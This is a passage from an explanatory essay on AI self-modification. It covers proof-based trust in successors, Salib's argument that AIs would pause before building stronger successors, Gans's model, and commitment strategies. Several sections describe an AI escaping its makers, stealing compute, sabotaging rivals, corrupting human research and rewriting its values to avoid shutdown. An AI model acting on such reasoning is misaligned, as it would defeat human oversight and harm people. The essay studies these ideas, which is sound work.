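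The problem can affect even simple improvements to a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the benefit of doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The faster machine might find the same rewrites sooner, but that is a benefit only if the rewrites are improvements. Löb's theorem is an obstacle if the machine tries to infer that they are improvements from the fact that its successor will have proved it. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the kind of agent they study would find it very difficult to prove any target theorem if its default plan was to keep choosing actions by proof.

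Limited computing power does not necessarily remove the obstacle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed.

But the obstacle applies only where the agent relies on general trust in its successor's proofs. If it can calculate what the successor will do, it can check the result directly. This may favour modifications that narrow the agent's options. Suppose the factory AI can install either of two steel-only plants. One runs a fixed program with no proof searcher, and the other has an improved searcher that may find further efficiency gains. The second plant may well have the higher expected value, but its output depends on rewrites that nobody has thought of yet. The AI can calculate the first plant's output from its axioms, so it may be able to approve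 only that plant, even though it cannot improve itself.

### A chain that runs out after seven rewrites

An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same for T₁, and so on. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains the axioms the agent needs to trust proofs in T₆. Every system in the chain is consistent under the assumption mathematicians usually make to show that ZFC is consistent.

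Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent starting at T₇ could rewrite itself only seven times by this method. At T₀ it could still approve a successor whose behaviour it could calculate directly, but not one whose proofs it had to trust.

The demand for proof narrows the agent's options because every rewrite uses up a level of trust that could have gone to another. An agent that starts with seven levels could accept only seven of ten successive 5 per cent improvements, raising its output by about 41 per cent instead of 63. It should therefore refuse a small gain when it expects larger ones later, or wait and combine several gains in a single rewrite. A designer could start the agent with a million levels, which would be plenty for most purposes, but each successor would still have to trust less than its predecessor.

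Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discuss parametric polymorphism, which replaces the known number of remaining levels with an unspecified number, κ. When a successor proves a statement about κ, the present agent may accept the same statement about κ − 1. Since κ is unspecified, both agents can use exactly the same axioms, and no rewrite visibly lowers the level. But trust still falls by one at each step. The agent is also limited to guarantees that survive this decrease, such as a guarantee that the plant will be safe for the next κ steps, which is weaker than a guarantee that it will always be safe.

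### The agent that never presses the button

An agent can also trust its successors too much. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave itself unchanged and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will eventually get pressed. It concludes that the goal will be met either way, so it can safely wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

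In the procrastination paradox, the agent always keeps its option to press the button, but the option is worthless because the agent never uses it. An agent that uses ZFC and does not assume its own proofs to be true cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the endless delay, and any solution to the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

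Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising infinite sequence of systems, in which each system can trust the next about a restricted class of statements. These statements claim that something holds at every time, and a computer must be able to check the claim for any particular time. One example is "for every time t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t". An agent that uses this sequence can justify an unlimited number of rewrites.

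A comparison of expected values can take the required form if the agent discounts later rewards. Let aₜ be the expected score of the new plan at time t, dₜ that of the default plan and γₜ the weight of that time, with every score between 0 and 1. The new plan is at least as good if, for every pair of cut-off times M and N,

(γ₀a₀ + … + γ_M a_M) + (γ_{M+1} + γ_{M+2} + …) ≥ γ₀d₀ + … + γ_N d_N

The left-hand side counts the new plan's score after time M as the highest possible, and the right-hand side counts the default's score after time N as zero. The effect of these assumptions shrinks to zero as M and N increase, so the inequality holds for all M and N exactly when the new plan is at least as good overall. If the scores and weights are computable, a computer can check the inequality for any single pair of M and N. The method does not extend to value functions that lack this structure.

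### Expected value in place of proof

An agent that acts on probabilities does not need certainty about its successor. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that probabilistic agents would tile. That year, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares report that this system suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based systems.

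*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected value. In the paper, an agent trusts a successor if it would not prefer to modify that successor when given the chance. The agents follow Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that an agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

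The first theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It never strictly prefers to modify itself, because a policy without self-modification can produce the same outward behaviour. Much the same reasoning applies to the agents Everitt and colleagues describe. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying, because an agent that has decided everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

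Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle" requires a theory of trust to allow for successors whose actions the agent cannot predict. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* extends the problem to successors far more intelligent than the agent reasoning about them. Someone who could predict every move of a better chess player would already play as well, so the agent has to base its trust in such a successor on more general knowledge of how it makes decisions.

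An agent that makes its choices one at a time fits this requirement better, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues give the example of an agent that must choose a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red this time too, and it would then have a reason to modify itself.

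The paper's main theorem assumes that such problems do not arise. The agent knows only that each later choice will have the highest expected value, and under several further assumptions it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Two of the assumptions are especially demanding. A self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must not underestimate how good its later choice will be, even though it does not know what that choice is. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. It describes its proofs as mathematical sketches.

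Like the theorem about harmless rewrites, this one does not cover efficiency gains. Demski and colleagues assume that only outward behaviour affects an agent's score, so the environment cannot reward it for its processor or the language of its code. But in the factory, a faster processor may be the change the AI is seeking.

### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

The assumption about later choices is hard to meet because a real agent has not finished its calculations. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Traditionally, an agent's probabilities fail if a bookmaker could offer bets that the agent would accept and that would be certain to lose it money. A bookmaker who already knew every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs could beat any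 agent that was still working them out. Logical induction therefore requires only that the agent's beliefs not be easy to exploit, given the complexity of the bookmaker's strategy and the computing it needs.

Demski and colleagues regard this as a starting point, partly because it handles beliefs about one's own beliefs well. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a problem for an updateless agent because it acts on the commitments it would have made at the start. The agent's complete list of beliefs at any moment is also much longer than any statement it has assigned a probability to by then, so it cannot treat that list as an observation to plan for. Sam Eisenstat has proposed an unpublished modification that deals with this second problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would produce a more realistic tiling theorem, but have not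 proved one.

In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski describes self-trust as the bottleneck in avoiding harmful self-modifications. The research question on MATS's *Abram Demski* page extends this to trust between two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress, and concerns when one should trust the other.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the assumption about later choices by letting the agent misjudge their value by up to ε. The agent may then prefer a self-modification, but by no more than ε. This preference disappears in the long run only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, for every available self-modification at once.

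Experience may not reduce the error for permanent changes. Demski and colleagues note that a learning agent cannot find out how good such a change is, because it will never have seen all the consequences. The ten-day factory avoids this problem because the AI can count its clips when the plant closes. If the plant ran forever, an AI that had given up aluminium could never be certain that the steel would last.

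## An AI that declines to build a stronger successor

Everitt and colleagues modelled agents that know exactly which goal they are giving their successors. An AI trained with machine learning may not know this, because training can give a system a goal that nobody intended. Salib argues that such an AI would usually refuse to build a more capable successor, or to turn itself into one, for the same reasons that lead people to fear advanced AI.

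A highly capable system would probably have the drives that Omohundro described, and nobody knows how to ensure that it pursues the goal its makers intend (the alignment problem). Both points also apply when the maker is an AI. Salib imagines a paperclip AI that builds a stronger system to collect steel. The new system begins to dismantle the hardware that the paperclip AI runs on, and when the paperclip AI tries to disable the new system, the new system destroys it.

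### Why the AI cannot simply copy its goal

The paperclip AI could try giving its successor the same objective function, the formula that scored its own behaviour during training. Salib expects most such formulas to reward an AI only for clips it makes itself, since a system would learn little from a reward that arrived whenever anyone in the world made a clip. A successor with a copy of that formula would value only its own clips, so it would compete with the original AI for steel. Salib accepts that this problem disappears if both systems are rewarded for every clip in the universe.

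But even a shared formula may not produce a shared goal. In training, an AI can learn to pursue something that was only correlated with its reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Chests always outnumbered keys in training, so the AI learned to collect every key. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest.

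An AI that earned rewards by bending metal into clips might come to value bending for its own sake. If it trained a successor with the same reward formula, the successor might find casting faster and come to value that instead. The successor would make more clips, but its maker would regard it as a failure because it did not value bending. The maker can copy the formula exactly, but the maker's real goal is spread across billions of numbers that it cannot interpret.

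Salib thinks this is the likely outcome for highly capable systems. Many goals earn the same reward in training, so a system will probably come across one of the unintended ones first. Concrete goals are also easier to plan for, just as people find it easier to plan breakfast than to maximise their number of descendants.

However, the risk has to be large to justify refusing. Suppose the paperclip AI can make 100 clips a day for ten days, and a successor would make 300 a day if it shared the goal and none if it did not. If the goal survives with probability q, building the successor at once yields 3,000q expected clips, which is more than the 1,000 from refusing if q is above 1/3. Building a successor that is g times as productive is better than never building it if q exceeds 1/g.

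Salib's AI follows a third plan, which is to pause until it has solved alignment. Suppose q is 0.6 today and would rise to 0.95 after research that does not interrupt production. Building at once yields 1,800 clips, while building after two days of research yields 2,480. Each further day of research reduces the total by 185 clips, so if the research took six days, the AI should build immediately. If q were only 0.2 today, the AI should wait however long the research took. The AI should therefore pause for a long time only if it thinks its successor would probably have the wrong goal.

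### Three abilities and the order in which they arrive

According to Salib, whether an AI would pause at all depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved system with its present goal. He considers the six orders in which an AI could gain them.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves until it recognises the risk, then pauses to solve alignment | Moderate |
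| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without pausing | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Holds back until it has solved alignment | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Holds back until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

The danger is high when the AI learns to align successors early, because it aligns them with itself and not with people.

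Salib considers the third order by far the most likely, because he expects easier abilities to arrive first. To recognise the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs machine learning skills beyond the state of the art. Alignment is harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one that is both capable and aligned. When Salib wrote the paper in 2024, GPT-4 could explain the standard arguments about AI risk but was not yet very good at machine learning research.

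Salib therefore predicts a plateau, where AIs of roughly human ability would decline to go further until they had solved alignment, and people would have a fair chance of solving it first. He adds that this depends on the AIs having a say. People could push capabilities past the human level themselves, or use narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals to do the research. Salib calls such systems a serious danger but does not count their work as self-improvement.

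He also argues that the dangerous orders are likely only in worlds that are safer for other reasons. If alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon, because they can already improve AI. This assumes that alignment is about equally hard for people and AIs. But an AI might have advantages that people lack, such as a simpler goal to pass on or the ability to experiment on copies of itself. It could then align its successors with itself while people were still struggling to align AI.

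Individual reluctance might also fail to prevent an arms race, as it arguably has among people. Salib thinks AIs could coordinate better than people, because at first there would be few of them and they might be able to show one another their code. They might also hold back human research by corrupting data or adding bugs.

### Gans's paperclip AI in the jungle

Salib found only one earlier academic paper that formally examined whether an AI would want to improve itself, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) by the economist Joshua Gans. Gans was responding to the fear that a paperclip AI would seize all the world's resources. He used a "jungle economy", a model by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in which stronger agents can take whatever weaker ones hold.

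The players are people, ranked by strength from 0 to 1, and a paperclip AI that starts with no resources and no strength. A person of strength s holds resources f(s), and the AI must spend c(y) to reach strength y. If it could make itself stronger directly, it would be left with

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

Suppose an AI can overpower the weakest people without using any resources, and can carry out each later step with the resources it has already taken. If each person's resources also exceed what the AI must use to overpower that person (f(s) > c′(s) for every s), the AI does best by continuing until it has taken everything.

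Gans then changes how self-improvement works. He assumes that an AI can improve only by employing separate AIs with narrower goals, because specialists learn faster, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The moves come in this order:

1. A person switches on the paperclip AI.
2. The paperclip AI decides whether to switch on a research specialist, which looks for better ways to make clips, or a power specialist.
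3. A research specialist, if there is one, decides whether to switch on a power specialist.
4. Stronger agents take what they want from weaker ones, and the paperclip AI makes clips from whatever it still has.

An agent loses control of an AI it switches on if the new AI has different interests, is stronger, and wants more resources than its maker and all weaker agents hold. A power specialist meets all three conditions. It would use everything it took to gain more power, and the paperclip AI would make no clips. The paperclip AI would make at least some clips without the specialist, so it does not switch the specialist on.

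The paperclip AI does switch on the research specialist, which has no power and whose resources it can withhold. The research specialist also refuses to create a power specialist, for the same reason the paperclip AI does. So the AI in this model does not refuse efficiency gains in general, and would accept a better way of making clips from steel.

A contract in which the paperclip AI tells the power specialist to hand over what it takes and then stop would not necessarily solve the problem. Gans points out that the specialist could never be certain that nobody would need it again, and it could not switch itself back on, so it would have a reason to keep running and gaining power. *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), on the blog Digitopoly, considers giving the paperclip AI an off switch for a "Terminator AI". The Terminator AI might see its maker as a threat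 because its maker held the switch.

Gans's two main assumptions are that an AI can improve only by building specialists and that it cannot solve alignment. Salib calls both debatable. Gans says that the danger returns if a single AI can improve while keeping its original goal. In *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018), he also allows that restraint may fail if an AI can solve the control problem with perfect confidence.

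A paperclip AI would not need to be certain that a power specialist would hand over the resources before switching it on. If the specialist could increase output a thousandfold, a chance slightly above one in a thousand would be enough. This calculation does not affect Gans's result because the chance in his model is zero.

### Improvements that leave the goal alone

Critics of Salib's argument point to improvements that seem unlikely to give the AI a new goal, such as faster hardware. Salib accepts that running the same program on better processors is relatively safe, but he considers the improvement limited. The AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people could notice. He also suggests that speed could create new priorities, since a human mind running very fast on a computer would value its time differently and struggle to deal with a slow physical world.

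With a fixed value function, higher speed would change the AI's plans but not what it values. A faster paperclip AI might avoid jobs that involved waiting for lorries, but it would still try to make as many paperclips as possible. Salib's worry is stronger for a trained system with less tidy goals. In a shorter forum version of the paper, Salib gives the example of an AI that has developed goals about managing its own computing resources. Those goals might conflict even with running faster.

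Salib also has a hard time ruling out algorithmic changes that the AI can prove harmless. Suppose the AI proves that a new multiplication routine always gives the same answers as the old one in half the time. Its decisions will follow the same goal as before, even if it cannot read that goal. The Löbian obstacle does not arise, because the AI checks the routine directly. But a change that makes the AI wiser must alter some of its decisions, so to approve that change, the AI needs to know whether the new decisions serve the old goal.

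In reply to comments on the forum version, Salib proposed counting as self-improvement only those changes that could plausibly alter an AI's goals in unplanned ways. This makes his claim easier to defend but weakens the prediction of a plateau, which now depends on how far an AI can get with safe changes. One commenter thought an AI could get well above the human level through changes such as better models of the world, more copies, better processors and narrow AIs that act as "fingers". Salib replied that safer changes were less likely to transform an AI's abilities, but neither he nor the commenter offered a measurement that would settle the matter.

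A simple goal may also be easier to pass on than a complicated one. If so, a paperclip AI could improve itself with more confidence than an AI with human-like values, and the more dangerous system would be less cautious. Salib's bending example counts against this, because "make clips" is a simple formula and training still produced a different goal. The argument is stronger for an AI that can write its successor's program directly and make it consult the formula. Salib notes that goals can't be read in current machine learning systems, but might be readable in other kinds of AI.

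### Small steps

An AI might also work up to large changes through small ones. A commenter on Salib's forum post imagined being a digital copy of a human mind. They would happily accept faster processors, then attach a calculator or a search engine, and use the added intelligence and experience to prove that deeper changes were safe. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* likewise suggests that AI systems might start with a slightly more capable successor that they could still trust.

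Small steps can still put the AI's goal at risk. Suppose each step raises output by 10 per cent and has an independent 1 per cent chance of replacing the goal with one that produces no clips. Each step then multiplies the expected number of clips by 1.1 × 0.99, or about 1.09, so a maximiser takes it. After 50 such steps, the original goal has only about a 60 per cent chance of having survived, but the expected number of clips is far higher than at the start. If each step raised output by only 1 per cent, the same risk would make every step slightly reduce the expected number of clips. Smaller steps are therefore worth taking only if the risk shrinks too.

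Experience could reduce the risk, as the commenter expects, but only if the AI can tell whether its goal has changed. Gradual drift is hard to detect because each new version judges the next step by the goal it has at that moment. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that small initial differences can lead a self-modifying AI to very different goals. Salib thinks an AI might be able to stop just before its values drifted, but perhaps only if it could already interpret its own workings.

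### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect improvement

In another supplement, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AIs that can improve themselves "probably will", because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. They expect an AI to fix whatever it currently regards as a flaw. Salib accepts that greater ability is useful, but doubts that an AI would benefit from improving itself if the improved system wanted something else.

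A story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes close to Salib's position. According to SuperSummary's study guide, an AI called Sable escapes from its makers and tries to improve itself. It finds that further training would change its goals, and that it is not intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand without changing them. Three years after emerging, it learns to understand its own thinking fully, rewrites itself and rapidly becomes superintelligent.

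Sable therefore pauses much as Salib predicts, but people do not benefit. During the pause it steals computing power, sabotages rival AI projects and releases a deadly virus. Salib's hopeful forecast assumes that people and AIs of similar ability would both work on alignment during this time. An AI that could coordinate thousands of copies might take control without becoming more intelligent. The story cannot show how likely this is, and Yudkowsky and Soares present its details as illustrations, not predictions.

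Sable also avoids the restraint in Gans's model. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage from the book describing versions of Sable that are smarter in narrow fields but "lobotomized so as to follow orders", including one that specialises in biomedicine. An AI that could reliably build such obedient specialists would have much less reason to fear them.

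### A different goal or fewer options

Salib's AI would refuse a successor that could do everything it can do and more, if that successor was likely to pursue a different goal. The narrowing argument gives no reason for this refusal, because no options disappear. An AI that was certain its goal would survive the steel rebuild could still object to losing aluminium, but Salib's argument would not support that objection, because the AI sees no risk to its goal.

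The two concerns can even lead to opposite choices. An AI that distrusts its successor may prefer one with fewer abilities, because such a successor could do less damage if it had the wrong goal. Sable's obedient specialists are narrow for this reason.

An AI has more reason to decline a rebuild that might corrupt its goal if it could not undo the rebuild. Suppose the steel supply is certain to last all ten days, so the factory AI loses nothing by giving up aluminium. The rebuild would raise output from 100 to 130 clips a day, but with probability r it would also corrupt the goal, and the plant would then make no clips. If the rebuild were permanent, the expected output would be 1,300(1 − r) clips, and the AI should accept only if r were below about 23 per cent. If the AI could detect the corruption after one day and restore the old system without further loss, it could still make 900 clips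 in the remaining nine days. The expected output would then be 1,300 − 400r clips, and the AI should accept if r were below 75 per cent.

Restoring the old system may be much harder than the calculation assumes. If steel failed, a rebuilt plant with its goal intact would try to restore its aluminium line. But as Salib told a commenter who suggested keeping backups, a successor with a new goal would want to preserve that goal, so it would not go back. A backup would protect the paperclip AI only if something outside the successor's control could restore it, which would be harder to arrange with a more capable successor.

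## Agents that gain by removing their own options

A backup that a successor cannot block protects the paperclip AI by taking a choice away from its future self. An agent can also give up an option in order to influence other agents. Both moves are commitments, and they can benefit the agent even if they add no speed and save no computing power. The rule that more options are never worse applies to an agent that acts alone, keeps its goal and uses its options well. In each of the following cases, at least one of these conditions fails.

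### Two lorries on a narrow road

Suppose the paperclip AI shares a road with an AI that cares only about making staples. Each has a lorry heading straight for the other's, and both AIs must decide at the same moment whether to swerve. Game theorists call this Chicken. The table gives the paperclip AI's result first and the staple AI's second, in thousands of clips or staples.

| | Staple AI swerves | Staple AI goes straight |
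|---|---|---|
| Paperclip AI swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Paperclip AI goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each AI does best by doing the opposite of the other, but nothing tells them which should give way. They may end up in a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random and neither can gain by changing its own odds. If the staple AI swerves with probability q, the paperclip AI expects:

- from swerving: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q
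- from going straight: 4q

The two are equal when q is 1/2, and each AI then averages 2.

Now suppose the paperclip AI deletes the software that lets its lorry swerve, and the staple AI sees this. The staple AI can get 1 by swerving or 0 by going straight, so it swerves. The paperclip AI gets 4, twice its earlier average, with fewer options than before.

The proof of the earlier rule assumes that a plan is worth the same whatever other options the AI has. Here, going straight is worth 2 to an AI that could still swerve and 4 to one that visibly cannot. The rule fails because another agent reacts to the options the paperclip AI has.

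### What a commitment requires

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) is the classic account of how agents can gain by removing their own options. It describes the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". According to Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten credited Schelling with first pointing out the strategic importance of firm commitments.

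One of his examples is a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he would walk away. The seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

The commitment helps only if the other side knows about it. If the staple AI never learns about the deleted software, it will keep swerving half the time, and the paperclip AI will still average 2.

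The other side must also believe that the change is permanent. In the house example, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. An AI has a similar problem, because a system that can delete its steering software can probably reinstall it. Being able to recover a lost option helped the AI in earlier cases, but here it is a disadvantage because the staple AI may not believe that the option has gone.

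Finally, an agent has to commit before its opponent does. If the staple AI has already deleted its ability to swerve, the paperclip AI gets 1 by keeping its steering and 0 by deleting it. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter who each sign a binding offer before receiving the other's. If the offers are incompatible, there is no sale. He adds that a person known to be unable to receive messages may have an advantage, because nobody else's commitment can deter him.

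Suppose both AIs must decide simultaneously whether to delete their steering, and will play the mixed equilibrium if neither does. If the other AI deletes with probability d, deleting is worth 4(1 − d) and keeping the steering is worth d + 2(1 − d). These are equal when d is 2/3, so in the symmetric equilibrium each AI deletes its steering with probability 2/3. Both delete it with probability 4/9, and the lorries are then certain to crash. Each AI averages 4/3, which is less than the 2 it would average if neither could delete its steering. Being able to give up an option is itself an extra option, and in this game having it makes both AIs worse off.

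### Giving up an alternative to the deal

An agent gains in Chicken by losing its ability to concede. The steel rebuild instead removes the paperclip AI's alternative to buying steel, which could weaken the AI's position.

Suppose only one company sells steel. After the rebuild, the plant makes 130 clips a day with steel and 40 from scrap without it. The supplier could raise its price by the equivalent of up to 90 clips a day, and the AI would still have no reason to stop buying. Even if the two sides split that amount equally, the AI would be left with 85 clips a day. The flexible plant can make 100 from aluminium, so no steel supplier can leave it with less than that.

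The rebuild could therefore be a mistake even if the steel never runs out. The AI should ask the supplier to commit to a price before it scraps the aluminium line.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described a man whose car breaks down in the desert. He offers a stranger a reward for driving him home, but he can pay it only when they arrive. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying would be worse for him once he was home, so he cannot convincingly promise to do it. Adams (1989) reports Parfit's conclusion that people disposed never to do what they believe will be worse for themselves are often worse off for it.

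Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version with numbers. The traveller will die without a lift, a loss equivalent to $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 on arrival and can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. If she is equally accurate about honest and dishonest travellers, the expected losses are:

- a traveller who will pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
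- a traveller who will not pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

According to the web article *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces. With these amounts, a traveller who will pay is better off than one who won't, as long as the driver is right slightly more than half the time.

An agent that follows causal decision theory judges each act by its effects. By the time it reaches the city, the rescue has already happened and paying would only lose it $1,000, so it will refuse. The agent can foresee this in the desert, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it there.

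If the agent could rewrite itself before the driver questioned it, causal decision theory would recommend removing the option to refuse to pay. The rewrite would cause the driver to expect payment and therefore rescue the agent, which would reduce the expected loss by $979,010.

The agent's value function stays fixed throughout, yet the agent expects its later self to depart from the plan that scores best now. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, explain such reversals by what the agent treats as settled. In the desert, its choice of program can still affect the driver's decision, but in the city nothing it does can change that decision. The rule about longer lists of options fails because another agent is predicting what this agent will do, and because this agent will not use the longer list as it would now choose.

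Causal decision theory does not recommend every useful commitment. In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" problem, a researcher copies an AI's original code and can release a virus that will cause each of them $150 million in damage. The AI can stop the virus by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if they conclude from the code that the AI would pay. Before the researcher decides, the AI can rewrite itself to refuse, but causal decision theory does not recommend doing so.

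An AI that refused such demands would never receive one. But a causal AI would decline to rewrite itself to refuse, because it reasons that a rewrite made now cannot affect an old copy of its code, and that if the virus is coming anyway, paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher predicts this, and the AI has to pay. If the AI were certain that the researcher would release the virus, it would even spend $49 million to stop anyone from installing the rewrite, since its total loss would still be less than $150 million. To commit first, a causal agent must therefore commit before the researcher copies its code.

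### Paying without being forced to

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a better decision theory would make the rewrite unnecessary. In their functional decision theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. The driver's prediction depends on the same function. When the agent considers refusing to pay, it reasons that the driver would probably have foreseen this and left it in the desert. It therefore pays when it reaches the city, although nothing forces it to.

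Such an agent can keep the option to refuse, because having the option does it no harm. Commitments also take foresight and sometimes money, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be better for an agent simply to act as it would have committed to act. They add that an agent using a correct decision theory should conclude that it ought to keep using that theory, whereas an agent using causal decision theory would conclude that it ought to stop using it in future problems of this kind.

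Some causal decision theorists accept that consequence. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and James Joyce as holding that it can be rational to plan one thing and later do another. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, makes a related argument against the philosopher David Gauthier. He imagines two people on a desert island who cannot deceive each other. One has acquired a disposition to always carry out threats, and regularly threatens to explode a bomb in order to enslave the other. The disposition might benefit the person who has it, but Parfit denies that this makes it rational to act on it.

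Both sides agree that a traveller who will predictably pay does better, but they disagree about whether paying is rational once the traveller has reached the city. An agent that follows causal decision theory has to change itself beforehand into one that will pay, while an agent that follows functional decision theory would pay without that change.

Functional decision theory requires an agent to reason about what would follow if a fixed function had a different output. Such a difference is logically impossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about it. The theory also helps only if others can predict the agent's decision. A staple AI that could inspect the lorry's steering but not the paperclip AI's reasoning might respond only if the steering were missing. A functional agent would then have the same reason as a causal one to remove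 the steering.

### When tomorrow's agent will score things differently

An agent may also bind itself because its later self will want something else. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz analysed this problem for people who give less weight to later benefits, at a rate that depends on how far away those benefits are.

Suppose the paperclip AI counts today's clips in full and gives every later clip half weight. On day two, it will be able to turn a batch of metal into 100 clips immediately or prepare the metal for a process that makes 150 clips on day three.

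| | 100 clips on day two | 150 clips on day three |
|---|---|---|
| Value as judged on day one | 50 | 75 |
| Value as judged on day two | 100 | 75 |

On day one, the AI prefers the slower process, but it can foresee that it will choose the quick one the next day. It gains 25 by its day-one standard if it disables the quick process overnight. An AI that did not foresee the reversal would leave both processes running and then abandon its plan.

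Giving later clips less weight does not by itself cause the reversal. If each day counted half as much as the day before, the AI would prefer the quick process on both days, by 50 to 37.5 on the first and 100 to 75 on the second. Strotz showed that an agent of this kind is sure to follow its plan only if it discounts at a constant rate, as the formula for U does with γ.

The AI in the table does not have a fixed value function in the sense used here, because it ranks the same two complete futures differently on different days. Its formula, "half weight for everything after today", stays the same, but the date that "today" refers to changes. In effect, the AI is a series of agents with different value functions, and each has a reason to restrict the next. It could avoid this conflict by rewriting its formula to give full weight to day one and half weight to all later dates. It would then have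 a fixed value function and would not need to disable anything.

The traditional illustration is Ulysses in Homer's *Odyssey*, who wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. He has his crew tie him to the mast and block their ears with wax. If the song changes what he wants, he resembles the AI with the moving "today". If he still wants to get home but the song makes him steer badly, his value function is fixed, but the assumption that he will use his options well is false. A maximiser with a fixed value function could have this second problem. For example, the factory AI might scrap its plastic line because of a scheduling fault it could not repair.

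### Changing the goal to get a better deal

Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed that an agent might alter its goal to make a commitment credible. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this idea, beginning with a story about a paperclip AI whose programmers are considering switching it off. The AI could promise to care about their welfare, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. It therefore rewrites its value function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires. This serves its original goal, because an AI that values both will make more paperclips than one that has been switched off.

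Miller and colleagues argue that an AI's best behaviour may include changing its value function. This is their answer to the objection that, if some new way of behaving would produce more clips, the AI could adopt it and keep its old value function. They imagine a villain who will destroy everything an agent cares about unless it adopts a new value function. He can scan the agent's value function, so acting as though it had changed would not satisfy him.

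The models of Everitt and colleagues and of Hibbard exclude this case because nobody in them can react to the AI rewriting its value function. Miller and colleagues assume instead that others can observe the value function at least partly. To gain from the rewrite, the AI must also care how others treat it, so an AI far stronger than everyone around it would have little reason to change.

In one of their examples, two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly has a value function that makes any share below $80 terrible, the other will probably accept $20. If both have such a function, neither gets anything, just as both lorries crash in a game of Chicken if neither can steer. In another example, an AI that values paperclips expects to meet enemies, so it publicly changes its value function to treat green paperclips as a disaster. Its enemies then make green paperclips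 to hurt it, which produces more of what it valued before the change.

The tactic is harder to use against blackmail. An AI could give itself a strong aversion to paying blackmailers, who might then leave it alone. But it would need a definition of blackmail that excludes a barista who refuses to hand over a coffee until the customer pays.

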